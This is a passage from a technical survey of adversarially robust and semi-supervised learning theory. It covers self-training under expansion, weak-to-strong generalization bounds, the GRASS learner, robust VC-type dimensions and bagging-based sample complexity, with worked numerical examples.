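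More data can even make a robustly trained classifier less accurate. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* finds this in a Gaussian mixture with a linear loss. Against a weak adversary, more data improves standard performance. Against a medium one it can help, then hurt, then help again, and against a strong one it soon begins to hurt. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds that, outside some special cases in its setting, adversarial training leaves a fixed loss of standard accuracy even with unlimited data.

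It is still unclear which kind of conflict image classifiers face. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that an accurate and robust classifier must exist because people easily recognize slightly altered images. Tsipras and colleagues respond to this kind of argument that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks also use fragile features that people ignore. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that images with different labels in standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust on them. This supports the view that the conflict is not inherent, but it doesn't show that a learner could find such a classifier from the available examples.

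Experiments disagree on how the size of the training set affects the loss of standard accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as the number of labels grew, as one would expect if limited data caused it. Tsipras and colleagues instead found that adversarial training helped with few examples and hurt with many, most clearly on MNIST. In the 2019 workshop paper, adversarial training on MNIST did not hurt even with many examples, and Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the difference to a better initialization of the network.

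For perturbations of 1/255 and 2/255, the CIFAR-10 results suggest that limited data causes most of the conflict between robustness and accuracy, since robust self-training was more accurate than standard training. At 8/255, robust training still lowered accuracy by several points, even with half a million extra images. Some of this drop may be inherent, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that perturbations of this size can make a small photograph unrecognizable to people. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabeled data would eliminate the conflict.

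## Self-training when classes expand under small changes

The guarantees for self-training so far cover linear predictors, and most of them assume Gaussian classes. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) replace both restrictions with a condition on how inputs of the same class neighbor one another. Under this condition, they prove that a classifier that is stable and fits the pseudo-labels has a lower standard error than the classifier that assigned them. The earlier inequality for fixed pseudo-labels could not guarantee this improvement because it involved no assumption about the data.

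### Neighbors, expansion and separation

Let B(x) be the set of altered versions of x that a classifier should classify the same way as x. In the simplest case, it contains every point within Euclidean distance r of x. It can also include augmented copies of x, such as crops and mirror images, and every point within r of each copy. Two inputs are neighbors if their sets overlap, so without augmentation neighbors are at most 2r apart.

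We can picture a class as an island and a set of its inputs as a patch of paint on it. The neighborhood of the set is the same patch after the paint has spread a distance 2r in every direction. A class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every patch V that covers at most a share a of its inputs spreads to a share of at least

min( c·P(V), 1 ).

Expansion fails if a class consists of separate groups that no chain of small changes connects. Suppose 10% of dog photographs form such a group, and the first classifier labels all of them as cats. A second classifier can repeat this mistake and still be perfectly stable.

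The other condition, separation, requires enough water between the islands of different classes. The correct labels must themselves be stable, except on a small share u of the inputs. (Wei and colleagues write μ for this share, which here already stands for the class mean.)

### The guarantee

Let g be the classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels, and let a be the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. The theorem requires a to be below 1/3 and every class to satisfy (a, c̄)-expansion for some c̄ above 3. The bound uses c, the smaller of c̄ and 1/a. The learner chooses the classifier f that minimizes

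(c + 1)/(c − 1) · P( f(x) ≠ g(x) ) + 2c/(c − 1) · (instability of f) − (error of g),

where instability now refers to the alterations in B(x). Wei and colleagues prove that the standard error of f is then at most

2/(c − 1) · (error of g) + 2c/(c − 1) · u.

For example, suppose g mislabels 12% of each class, c̄ is 6 and u is 0.5%. Since 1/0.12 is about 8.3, c is also 6. The bound is 0.4 × 12% + 2.4 × 0.5% = 6%, half the error of the pseudo-labels. The improvement disappears if the classes are so close together that u is 3% or more. It also disappears as c approaches 3, because the factor 2/(c − 1) approaches 1.

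The learner uses labels only to train g. Wei and colleagues have another theorem for learning without labels. It requires patches of up to half a class to expand by some factor c above 1. This learner picks the most stable classifier that assigns every label to enough inputs, a condition that excludes constant classifiers. Once the classes are correctly named, the classifier's error is at most max( c/(c − 1), 2 )·u, which is 1.5% when c = 1.5 and u = 0.5%. A few labels could be enough to name the classes, much as one label determines the sign of the principal component in the Gaussian model.

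### Why a stable classifier cannot copy most mistakes

Without the stability term, the best f would be g, with all its mistakes. To see how stability prevents this, suppose there are two classes, f is perfectly stable, and u = 0. In each class, 12 of every 100 inputs have wrong pseudo-labels, and f copies v of these mistakes.

With c = 6, the v inputs have a neighborhood of at least 6v inputs in the same class. At most 12 of those have wrong pseudo-labels, so at least 6v − 12 have correct ones. Two neighbors share an allowed alteration, and a stable f must give both of them the label it gives to that shared point. It therefore mislabels these 6v − 12 inputs as well, which puts it in conflict with their correct pseudo-labels. It also disagrees with the 12 − v wrong pseudo-labels it did not copy. Altogether f disagrees with g on at least

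(6v − 12) + (12 − v) = 5v

inputs. The correct classifier disagrees with g on only 12. If v is above 2.4, f fits the pseudo-labels worse than the truth does and cannot be the minimizer.

Therefore, f repeats at most 2.4 of the wrong pseudo-labels. Since it disagrees with at least 9.6 of the wrong pseudo-labels and with no more than 12 pseudo-labels in total, it disagrees with at most 2.4 correct ones. Its error is at most 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8%, which is the 0.4 × 12% in the bound.

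The argument holds even when the wrong pseudo-labels are arranged in the worst possible way, whereas in the Gaussian proof they only shortened the estimate of μ. Because the argument covers every arrangement, it leaves some error that more unlabeled inputs cannot remove.

### Gaussian classes expand

Of all sets containing a given share of a normal distribution, a half-space grows the least when its boundary moves outward by a fixed distance. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and it reduces expansion to a one-dimensional calculation. Let σ again be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. If neighbors can be σ apart, a half-space with 50% of the class grows to 84%, a factor of about 1.7. If they can be 3σ apart, a half-space with 16% grows to 98%, a factor of about 6.1. Smaller sets grow by larger factors. Wei and colleagues round these results to (0.5, 1.5)-expansion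 and (0.16, 6)-expansion.

Separation requires the class means to be at least on the order of σ√(log d) apart. The running example has ten million dimensions, a σ of 100, and means about 63σ apart, so it easily meets this condition.

Neighbors are far closer together than actual data points are. In the example, 3σ is 300, while two random inputs from the same class are about 447,000 apart. No two inputs in a realistic sample would be neighbors, so a method that passes labels from one training input to the next could not use expansion. Expansion is a property of the whole distribution, and the learner relies on its classifier to extend stability from the sample to the inputs in between.

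Wei and colleagues also consider classes generated by applying a function to a normally distributed vector, as an image generator does. If the function stretches or shrinks distances by at most a factor of κ, the same expansion holds with a radius κ times as large. The boundary between such classes can be far from linear.

### Stability at one radius and attacks at another

The theorem bounds only the standard error of f, but the same objective also limits its instability. Since the correct classifier is one of the candidates, f can be less stable than the correct classifier only if it fits the pseudo-labels better. It can fit them better by no more than its own error rate, so

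instability of f ≤ u + (c + 1)/(2c) · (standard error of f).

In the numerical example, this gives 0.5% + 7/12 × 6% = 4%, so the robust error is at most 6% + 4% = 10%. This bound covers only changes in B(x), and an adversary may be able to make larger ones.

In the Gaussian example, neighbors 3σ apart correspond to r = 150. A Euclidean ball of this radius contains every ℓ∞ perturbation of size up to 0.047, but the adversary can make perturbations as large as ε = 0.25, so a classifier could meet the guarantee and still fail under attack.

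Using the attack itself as B(x) does not work. Neighbors could then differ by up to 0.5 in each coordinate, but the noise in the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 100. If a set contains the 16% of a class with the lowest values in that coordinate, a shift of 0.5 enlarges it only to about 16.1% of the class, far short of a factor of 3.

The learner can instead choose a ball large enough to contain the whole attack, with radius ε√d ≈ 791. The classes here are still well separated at that radius, and expansion is so strong that c is limited only by 1/a. With ten labels, g errs on 16% of the inputs, c is about 6.3, and the bounds are 6% for standard error and about 9% for robust error. These bounds assume unlimited unlabeled data and are much weaker than those from the Gaussian theorems, where robust error goes to practically zero. With a single label, the theorem would not apply,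 because g errs on 38% of the inputs.

A larger ball is more of a problem on photographs. The smallest Euclidean ball that contains every ℓ∞ perturbation of size 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a radius of about 1.74. It also contains many changes the adversary could not make, such as turning one black pixel white. A larger radius improves expansion and covers stronger attacks, but it also raises u because more inputs are close to another class.

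### The version for neural networks and finite samples

The objective above averages over the whole distribution. For a neural network trained on m unlabeled inputs, Wei and colleagues replace its probabilities with counts on the sample, and they count an input as safe only if the network's prediction has a sufficient margin. Their "all-layer margin" is the size of the smallest simultaneous disturbance of all the network's layers that changes the prediction. With high probability, the standard error of the network is at most

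(c + 1)/(c − 1) · A + 2c/(c − 1) · S − (error of g) + Õ( √q · Σ‖Wᵢ‖ · (1/t₁ + 1/t₂) / √m ),

plus a smaller term. A is the share of sample inputs on which the margin for the pseudo-label is at most t₂. S is the share on which some alteration in B(x) brings the margin for the original prediction down to t₁ or less. The Wᵢ are the weight matrices, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and q is the width of the widest hidden layer. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms.

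If a network had small weights and both A and S were zero on a large enough sample, the bound would be negative. The assumptions rule out such a network, so a network with small weights cannot fit all the wrong pseudo-labels and also be stable.

The required number of inputs grows polynomially with the size of the network, while older methods that reconstruct the distribution from nearby inputs need a number exponential in the dimension. But the requirement is still very large. For ten layers of width 500, with ‖Wᵢ‖ = 10 and both margins equal to 1, the last term falls to 5% only at about eight billion inputs, even if the hidden factors are 1. The bound is therefore useful for showing what the requirement depends on, but much less useful for planning an experiment.

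### Gradient steps in broader mixture models

The expansion theorem describes the best classifier for an objective but does not show that training finds it. Frei and colleagues analyze a training algorithm, the repeated gradient steps described earlier, but only for linear classifiers. The current classifier assigns the pseudo-labels, so they always match its predictions, and a step can lower the loss only by moving the decision boundary away from nearby inputs. In the two-class mixtures they study, this tends to rotate the boundary into the sparse region between the classes.

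The proof makes this precise using the angle between the weight vector and μ. As long as the classifier's error is below a fixed constant, the average step moves the weight vector towards μ by at least a constant times the squared sine of the angle. Progress slows as the angle shrinks, but it does not reverse until the angle is small enough for the required accuracy.

Frei and colleagues also show that ordinary logistic regression can produce a first classifier below that constant with on the order of d labels. They describe this number of labels as constant because it does not depend on the final accuracy, but it grows with the dimension. It is also much larger than the n₀ labels of the Gaussian theorem, which assumes that the distance between the classes grows with d. The logistic regression result also needs widely separated classes. For normal noise, its formula requires each class mean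 to be at least about 100 standard deviations from the origin. The classes practically never overlap at that distance, so the algorithm probably needs far less separation than the formula requires.

### Attempts to measure expansion

Nobody can check every small subset of a real class, so Wei and colleagues tested one important subset, the mistakes of a trained classifier. They used images from a generator called BigGAN, which gave them access to the whole distribution instead of a fixed sample. They sorted the images into ten broad classes, such as dogs, boats and fruit, and trained a network that classified 93.7% of them correctly. For 200 images per class, they then searched the generator's output for a similar image that the network misclassified.

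The search found a misclassified image within a Euclidean distance of 19.8 for 20% of the images, and the pairs look nearly identical. The network's mistakes cover 6.3% of the distribution, so their neighborhood is about 3.2 times as large. This is just above the required factor of 3 and would guarantee only a small improvement. The true factor for this set may be higher because an imperfect search can miss neighbors, but other subsets may expand less.

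Self-training with a stability term then raised accuracy to 95.7%. The new network correctly classified 67% of the misclassified neighbors that the search had found, not counting those almost identical to the starting image. It did so more often when the neighbor was closer to the starting image. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, since distance would not matter if self-training corrected mistakes for unrelated reasons.

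*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) made the condition easier to test. It requires expansion only for sets that some classifier in the learner's class could produce, and proves that expansion can then be checked with a finite sample. The paper tested this on film reviews. A crude rule labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and left ties unlabeled. The final classifier was linear and used features from a pretrained language model. Paraphrases of a review counted as its neighbors.

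They measured expansion from the correctly labeled reviews to the wrongly labeled ones. A value of 0.85 means that any large enough set containing, for example, 60% of the correctly labeled reviews has at least 51% of the wrongly labeled ones as neighbors.

| True class | Wrong pseudo-labels | Measured expansion | Bound on final error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
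| Positive reviews | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The final error is the worst of five runs. Self-training corrected most mistakes on negative reviews but gave no net improvement on positive ones, as the bounds suggested it might. The theorem of Wei and colleagues would also have given almost no guarantee here, because 33% wrong pseudo-labels limit c to about 3.03. Lang and colleagues estimated the worst-case expansion by training many classifiers and keeping the lowest value they found, so the true minimum could be lower. A single task with two classes is also limited evidence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on their theory and traces expansion to "overlap" points, from which the final model can learn patterns that the first one misses.

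Lang and colleagues also weaken the stability requirement. If the classes satisfy a stricter form of expansion, a classifier only needs to give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbors. The guarantee then holds even if every input has an adversarial example nearby, so a classifier can correct many wrong pseudo-labels without being robust.

### Pseudo-labels in robust training

The robust self-training loss of Carmon and colleagues has nearly the same form as the objective of Wei and colleagues. In Wei and colleagues' objective, the stability term has between 1.5 and 2 times the weight of the pseudo-label term for any c above 3. Carmon and colleagues used a factor of 6, but it is not comparable because their smooth losses are on a different scale.

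Ghosh and colleagues describe a common alternative that applies an adversarial loss directly to the pseudo-labels. This loss counts an input as an error if f disagrees with its pseudo-label or is unstable there. If the pseudo-label is wrong, the input already counts as an error when f predicts the true label, so becoming unstable there does not increase the loss. The bound on instability above therefore does not carry over to this loss.

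Wei and colleagues noticed a similar weakness when transferring classifiers between image collections, for example from plain to colored digits. Adding a stability penalty to pseudo-labeling raised accuracy on all six pairs of collections, by between 0.3 and 19 points. But the penalty did little for images whose pseudo-label the network rejected, because its predictions on them had low confidence and could easily change. The researchers then let the network ignore some pseudo-labels and rewarded confident predictions on those images instead, which added another 1 to 12 points. Training without any pseudo-labels did worse than no adaptation on five of the six pairs. They ran each experiment once and measured only standard accuracy.

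Recent robust training methods still use pseudo-labels but change what the network learns from them. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) argues that earlier methods used unlabeled data to improve overall robustness without examining how it could help a network learn robust features.

Expansion may also explain Wang and colleagues' method better than the Gaussian theorem they cite, because the theorem requires fresh inputs and the method uses altered copies. In Wei and colleagues' theory, these copies belong to B(x). Stronger augmentation gives each image more neighbors and so raises c, as long as the altered images still show the same class. The theory still requires a large sample of different images to ensure stability between them.

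## Worst-case guarantees without assumptions on the data

All the label savings so far have depended on some property of the data, such as Gaussian classes, consistent alterations or expansion. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, ask how many labeled and unlabeled examples a robust learner needs if the data can follow any distribution.

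In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner starts with a class H of classifiers and no knowledge of the data distribution. Whatever the distribution is, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a classifier with error at most ρ. The number of labels this takes depends mainly on the VC dimension of H, written VC, which measures how flexibly the classifiers in H can label inputs. If some classifier in H never errs, the learner needs on the order of VC/ρ labeled examples. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1, so doubling d roughly doubles the number of labels needed.

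Let U(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the adversary can produce, including x itself. The set can have any shape. Attias and colleagues first assume that some classifier in H has zero robust error, an assumption they call robust realizability.

### Two dimensions for robust learning

The number of labels depends on VC_U, the largest number of inputs x₁, …, x_k such that, for every way of labeling them, some classifier in H assigns the label of each xᵢ to every point in U(xᵢ). A classifier whose prediction changes within any U(xᵢ) does not count, so VC_U is never larger than the VC dimension.

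Fully supervised robust learning depends on a larger measure, the robust shattering dimension RS_U, which is the largest number of points that H can robustly shatter. To robustly shatter points p₁, …, pₖ, H needs two fixed inputs for each pᵢ, zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻, that the adversary can turn into pᵢ. For every way of assigning a plus or minus to each point, some classifier in H must be positive on all of U(zᵢ⁺) for every pᵢ assigned a plus and negative on all of U(zᵢ⁻) for every pᵢ assigned a minus.

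If zᵢ⁺ occurs in the data, a robust classifier must label pᵢ positive, and if zᵢ⁻ occurs, it must label pᵢ negative. A learner that has seen neither input can only guess the label of pᵢ. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* uses this to prove that a supervised learner needs at least on the order of RS_U/ρ labeled examples. But the learner only needs to know which of the two inputs occurs, and it can learn this from an unlabeled input.

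VC_U is at most RS_U, which is at most the VC dimension, and both gaps can be arbitrarily large. Attias and colleagues give a class with VC_U = 0 and unlimited RS_U. A version with 1,000 pairs of inputs, xᵢ and zᵢ, shows how it works. The sets U(xᵢ) and U(zᵢ) share exactly one point pᵢ, and sets from different pairs do not overlap. Apart from the shared points, every classifier in the class labels U(xᵢ) positive and U(zᵢ) negative. The classifiers differ only on the shared points, where they produce all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings. (The appendix swaps two signs in this definition, which would make every shared point positive.)

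No classifier in this example labels all of U(xᵢ) negative or all of U(zᵢ) positive, so VC_U is 0. RS_U is 1,000, because a classifier can label each shared point positive along with the rest of U(xᵢ) or negative along with the rest of U(zᵢ). A perfectly robust classifier exists only if at most one input from each pair (xᵢ, zᵢ) occurs in the data.

If all pairs are equally likely, a learner with m examples has missed about e^(−m/1000) of them. It guesses the shared point in each missed pair and is wrong half the time. The learner needs about 3,900 examples to bring the robust error down to 1%, and none of them need labels, because the class already determines the label of every unaltered input. Without unlabeled data, it would need about 3,900 labeled examples.

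Linear classifiers have the same kind of gap. Suppose the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and the adversary can move them by up to r. According to Attias and colleagues, VC_U is then 1/r², however large d is. But RS_U is at least d. To see why, take d points in general position on a flat boundary through the center of the ball, and place zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ at a distance r on either side of each point. A slight tilt of the boundary can put any subset of the points on its positive side and the rest on its negative side. If the tilt is small enough, the boundary does not cut through the radius-r ball around zᵢ⁺ for any positive point or around zᵢ⁻ for any negative one.

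With 3,072 dimensions and r = 0.1, VC_U is about 100 and RS_U is over 3,000. This worst case requires inputs so close to the boundary that an attack can almost reach it. If every input were at least 2r from the boundary, standard margin bounds would guarantee robustness without unlabeled data, using on the order of 1/r² labels for a fixed target error.

### A learner in four steps

Attias and colleagues call their method GRASS, for "generic adversarially-robust semi-supervised" learner. It has four steps:

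1. Turn each classifier in H into a partial classifier, which is undefined at every x where the original gives different labels within U(x). An undefined answer always counts as a mistake.
2. Use the labeled examples and this partial class to learn a first classifier h₁ with a standard error of at most ρ/3.
3. Pseudo-label the unlabeled inputs with h₁.
4. Train a final classifier h₂ on the pseudo-labeled inputs with a supervised method for robust learning that can cope with wrong labels.

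Apart from the first step, this is robust self-training. The first step reduces the number of labels needed, which would otherwise be on the order of VC/ρ. An undefined answer cannot contribute to a labeling, so the partial class has a VC dimension of only VC_U.

The classifier in H with zero robust error fails against the pseudo-labels only where h₁ is wrong, which is on at most ρ/3 of inputs. Given enough inputs, the robust learner does at most ρ/3 worse, so the final classifier, h₂, has a robust error of at most 2ρ/3 against the pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels differ from the true labels on at most ρ/3 of inputs, so the robust error of h₂ against the true labels is at most ρ.

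In the Gaussian model, the first classifier could be wrong on a third of the inputs because its mistakes largely canceled out. Here the proof adds the mistakes up, so h₁ must have a standard error no more than a third of the target robust error. The guarantee therefore shows that an accurate but fragile classifier is enough to train a robust one, but unlike results based on expansion, it does not show that pseudo-labels can improve accuracy.

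GRASS needs

labels: O( (VC_U/ρ)·log²(VC_U/ρ) + log(1/δ)/ρ )

unlabeled inputs: Õ( VC·VC*/ρ + log(1/δ)/ρ ).

The dual VC dimension VC* reverses the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in H whose outputs form every possible pattern as the input varies, and it can be as large as 2^(VC+1) − 1.

The label count is close to optimal because, as Attias and colleagues show, a learner needs at least on the order of VC_U/ρ labels even with unlimited unlabeled data. The total number of examples must be at least on the order of RS_U/ρ. As in the Gaussian lower bound, unlabeled data therefore reduce the number of labels needed but not the total number of inputs.

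### When no classifier in the class is perfect

Let η now be the lowest robust error of any classifier in H. With on the order of VC_U/ρ² labels, up to logarithmic factors, GRASS guarantees a robust error of at most

3η + ρ.

If the best classifier has a robust error of 5%, the guarantee is 15% plus ρ. The factor of 3 comes from the same three steps of the proof. The first classifier can now have a standard error of η + ρ/3, so the best classifier in H can have a robust error of up to 2η + ρ/3 against the pseudo-labels. The robust learner adds ρ/3, and switching back to the true labels adds another η + ρ/3.

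Getting to η + ρ takes many more labels. Attias and colleagues state that the learner then needs at least on the order of RS_U/ρ² labels, even if it knows the input distribution exactly. RS_U is also the dimension that determines how many labels supervised learning needs, so the saving in labels disappears.

Their proof is only a sketch and does not fully support the claim. It compares distributions that differ in how often the inputs occur, so a learner who knows these frequencies could tell the distributions apart without labels. But the example with 1,000 pairs can be changed to show that labels are needed again. Suppose both inputs in each pair now occur, xᵢ twice as often as zᵢ. In a random three quarters of the pairs, xᵢ is positive and zᵢ is negative, and in the rest both are negative. A learner cannot tell from the input frequencies which pairs contain a positive input.

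The best classifier in the class has a robust error of about 42%. A learner without labels cannot do better than 50%, because labeling xᵢ robustly positive rules out labeling zᵢ robustly negative. To get halfway from 50% to 42%, the learner must see the label of xᵢ in at least a sixth of the pairs, which takes about 270 labeled examples. The number of labeled examples needed grows in proportion to the number of pairs, although VC_U stays at 0.

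Attias and colleagues also state that no learner with only on the order of VC_U labels can guarantee a factor below 3/2 in place of the 3. Their proof sketch assumes that a learner without labels has an error of 3/4 on a pair where the best classifier in the class has an error of 1/2. But a learner could flip a coin for each pair and give everything in both sets the same label, for an expected error of only 1/2. The modified example supports a factor of 1.2, since 50% is 1.2 times the best error of about 42%. They leave the best possible factor as an open question.

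### Ordinary learning has no comparable gap

If the adversary cannot change anything, U(x) contains only x, and VC_U, RS_U and the VC dimension are all equal. The theory then does not guarantee that unlabeled data reduces the number of labels needed, which fits earlier work on ordinary semi-supervised learning. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) concluded that unlabeled data cannot improve worst-case guarantees on sample size without very strong assumptions. They conjectured that something similar holds for every class of classifiers and every distribution of inputs.

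For example, suppose the task is to find a cut-off on a line, with negative inputs below it and positive ones above. After n labels, the cut-off must lie between the highest negative and the lowest positive example. Choosing one end of this gap gives an expected error of about 1/n. With unlimited unlabeled data, the learner can work out the distribution of the inputs and choose the point that divides the gap's probability in half. This lowers the expected error to about 1/(2n), which saves only about half of the labels.

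Later work found exceptions. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) challenged the belief that savings must be marginal. According to Attias and colleagues, it shows that the saving can be arbitrarily large for classes of infinite VC dimension, but is bounded if the class contains both constant classifiers. *Unlabeled Data* (Singh et al., 2008) describes large classes of problems in which semi-supervised learning clearly beats supervised learning, sometimes in how fast the error falls. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019) examines the conditions for such faster rates.

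An unlabeled input can rule out classifiers in robust learning, but not in ordinary learning, where any classifier could be right about it. If some classifier in H is perfectly robust, the learner can discard any classifier that is unstable on an input in the data.

The strongest guarantee therefore also depends on an assumption about the data. Robust realizability requires that the boundary of some classifier in H is some distance away from every input, which is the kind of link between inputs and labels that Ben-David and colleagues had in mind. Attias and colleagues show that, under this assumption, on the order of VC_U/ρ labels, up to logarithmic factors, are also enough for a low standard error, even if the VC dimension is infinite. Only the 3η + ρ guarantee holds for every distribution, and it gives no information once η reaches one third.

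### Choosing a classifier from the class

GRASS may return a classifier outside H, such as a majority vote. A proper learner must choose from H itself. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner proved in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* that on the order of VC/ρ labels and M/ρ unlabeled inputs are enough for a proper learner under robust realizability, up to logarithmic factors. M is the VC dimension of the "margin class", the collection of regions where the classifiers in H are unstable.

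The learner discards every classifier that errs on a labeled example or is unstable on an unlabeled one, and returns any that remains. With enough data, every remaining classifier has standard error and instability each at most ρ, so its robust error is at most 2ρ. This result supplies the sample sizes that Zhai and colleagues left open for the split into accuracy and stability, but only when M is finite, as it is for linear classifiers and the usual kinds of perturbation.

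Robust learning requires a single classifier that is both accurate and stable. Ashtiani and colleagues construct a class in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and another is perfectly stable, and show that standard error and instability alone may still not be enough to identify the most robust classifier.

If M is infinite, a proper learner can fail with any finite amount of data. Attias and colleagues adapt an example from the 2019 paper with 3m inputs, where every classifier in the class is unstable on exactly m of them. The data contain only the 2m inputs on which one particular classifier is stable. Seeing m examples doesn't determine which of the other inputs can occur, so a proper learner may choose a classifier that is unstable on many that do. For any proper learning rule, there is a distribution on which the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Unlabeled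 inputs do not help, because the labels carry no information here.

An improper learner avoids this problem. Each classifier in the example fails on some altered copies, but no two fail on the same one, so a majority vote of three different classifiers is right everywhere.

### Better bounds for supervised learning

In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, showed that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension. The method draws many random samples from the training data, with replacement. For each sample, it chooses a classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on that sample, and the final answer is the majority vote. Under robust realizability,

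O( (VC + log(1/δ))/ρ )

labeled examples are enough. The best earlier bound for general classes was on the order of VC·VC*/ρ. For a VC dimension of 20, VC* can be about 2.1 million, which makes the product about 42 million.

The proof first supposes that the adversary must decide in advance which altered copy to use for each input. A classifier with no robust errors on its sample is also right about the chosen copies of that sample. Ordinary VC theory then limits how often such classifiers err on the chosen copies of new inputs. This limit still holds if the adversary chooses the copy that fools the largest share of all the classifiers the method could produce. So for most inputs, no altered copy fools more than a small share of these classifiers, and their majority vote is right about every copy. A single classifier lacks this guarantee because the adversary can choose copies that fool that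 particular classifier.

This result reduces the largest possible advantage of unlabeled data. Attias and colleagues had noted that even without their first step, GRASS would need only on the order of VC labels, while the best supervised bound at the time was roughly 2^VC. Supervised learning is now known to need at most on the order of VC labels too, so that exponential advantage no longer exists.

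The advantage from the first step remains wherever VC_U is much smaller than RS_U. In the example with 1,000 pairs, RS_U and the VC dimension are both 1,000, so Montasser's upper bound matches the lower bound for supervised learning up to a constant. For linear classifiers, RS_U is at least d and the VC dimension is d + 1, so the gap between d and 1/r² also remains. In general, unlabeled data can now reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of about VC/VC_U.

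The table shows the number of examples each result requires under robust realizability. All entries are divided by ρ, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Labels | Unlabeled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, lower bound | RS_U | none |
| Supervised, 2019 upper bound | VC·VC* | none |
| Supervised, Montasser | VC | none |
| Semi-supervised and proper, Ashtiani and colleagues | VC | M |
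| Semi-supervised, Attias and colleagues | VC_U | VC·VC* |

Montasser's result should also remove the exponential factor from the unlabeled requirement in the last row. GRASS can use any robust supervised learner in its fourth step, and Montasser gives a version of the new learner that tolerates wrong labels. Using that version directly requires on the order of VC/ρ² unlabeled inputs. The refinement that Attias and colleagues apply to the older learner should reduce this to about VC/ρ.

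### Computing time and practical training

These theorems bound the number of examples needed and mostly leave out the computation. In the first step of GRASS, the learner must know where each classifier is stable under every allowed alteration, which is hard to determine for a neural network even at one input. For the second step, Attias and colleagues use an algorithm that compares all the labelings the class can produce on the training inputs together with the new one, and there can be a huge number of these. Choosing the partial classifier with the fewest mistakes on the sample would be simpler, but that rule can fail for partial classes.

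Bagging is much simpler, and its training runs can happen in parallel. But the number of runs grows with VC*. Montasser proves that this growth is unavoidable for learners that can access the class only through an algorithm that returns a classifier with the fewest robust errors on a chosen sample. For some classes, a learner that calls this algorithm fewer than VC* times has a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has. A class with a VC dimension of 20 could require about two million training runs. But for many natural classes, including linear classifiers, VC* is no larger than the VC dimension or a polynomial in it.

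Each run also has to find a classifier with the fewest possible robust errors, but adversarial training only does this approximately. A network with millions of weights also typically has a VC dimension in the millions, so Montasser's bound would require far more labels than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. VC_U might be much smaller for such a network, but calculating it would require knowing which labelings the network can keep fixed under every allowed alteration.
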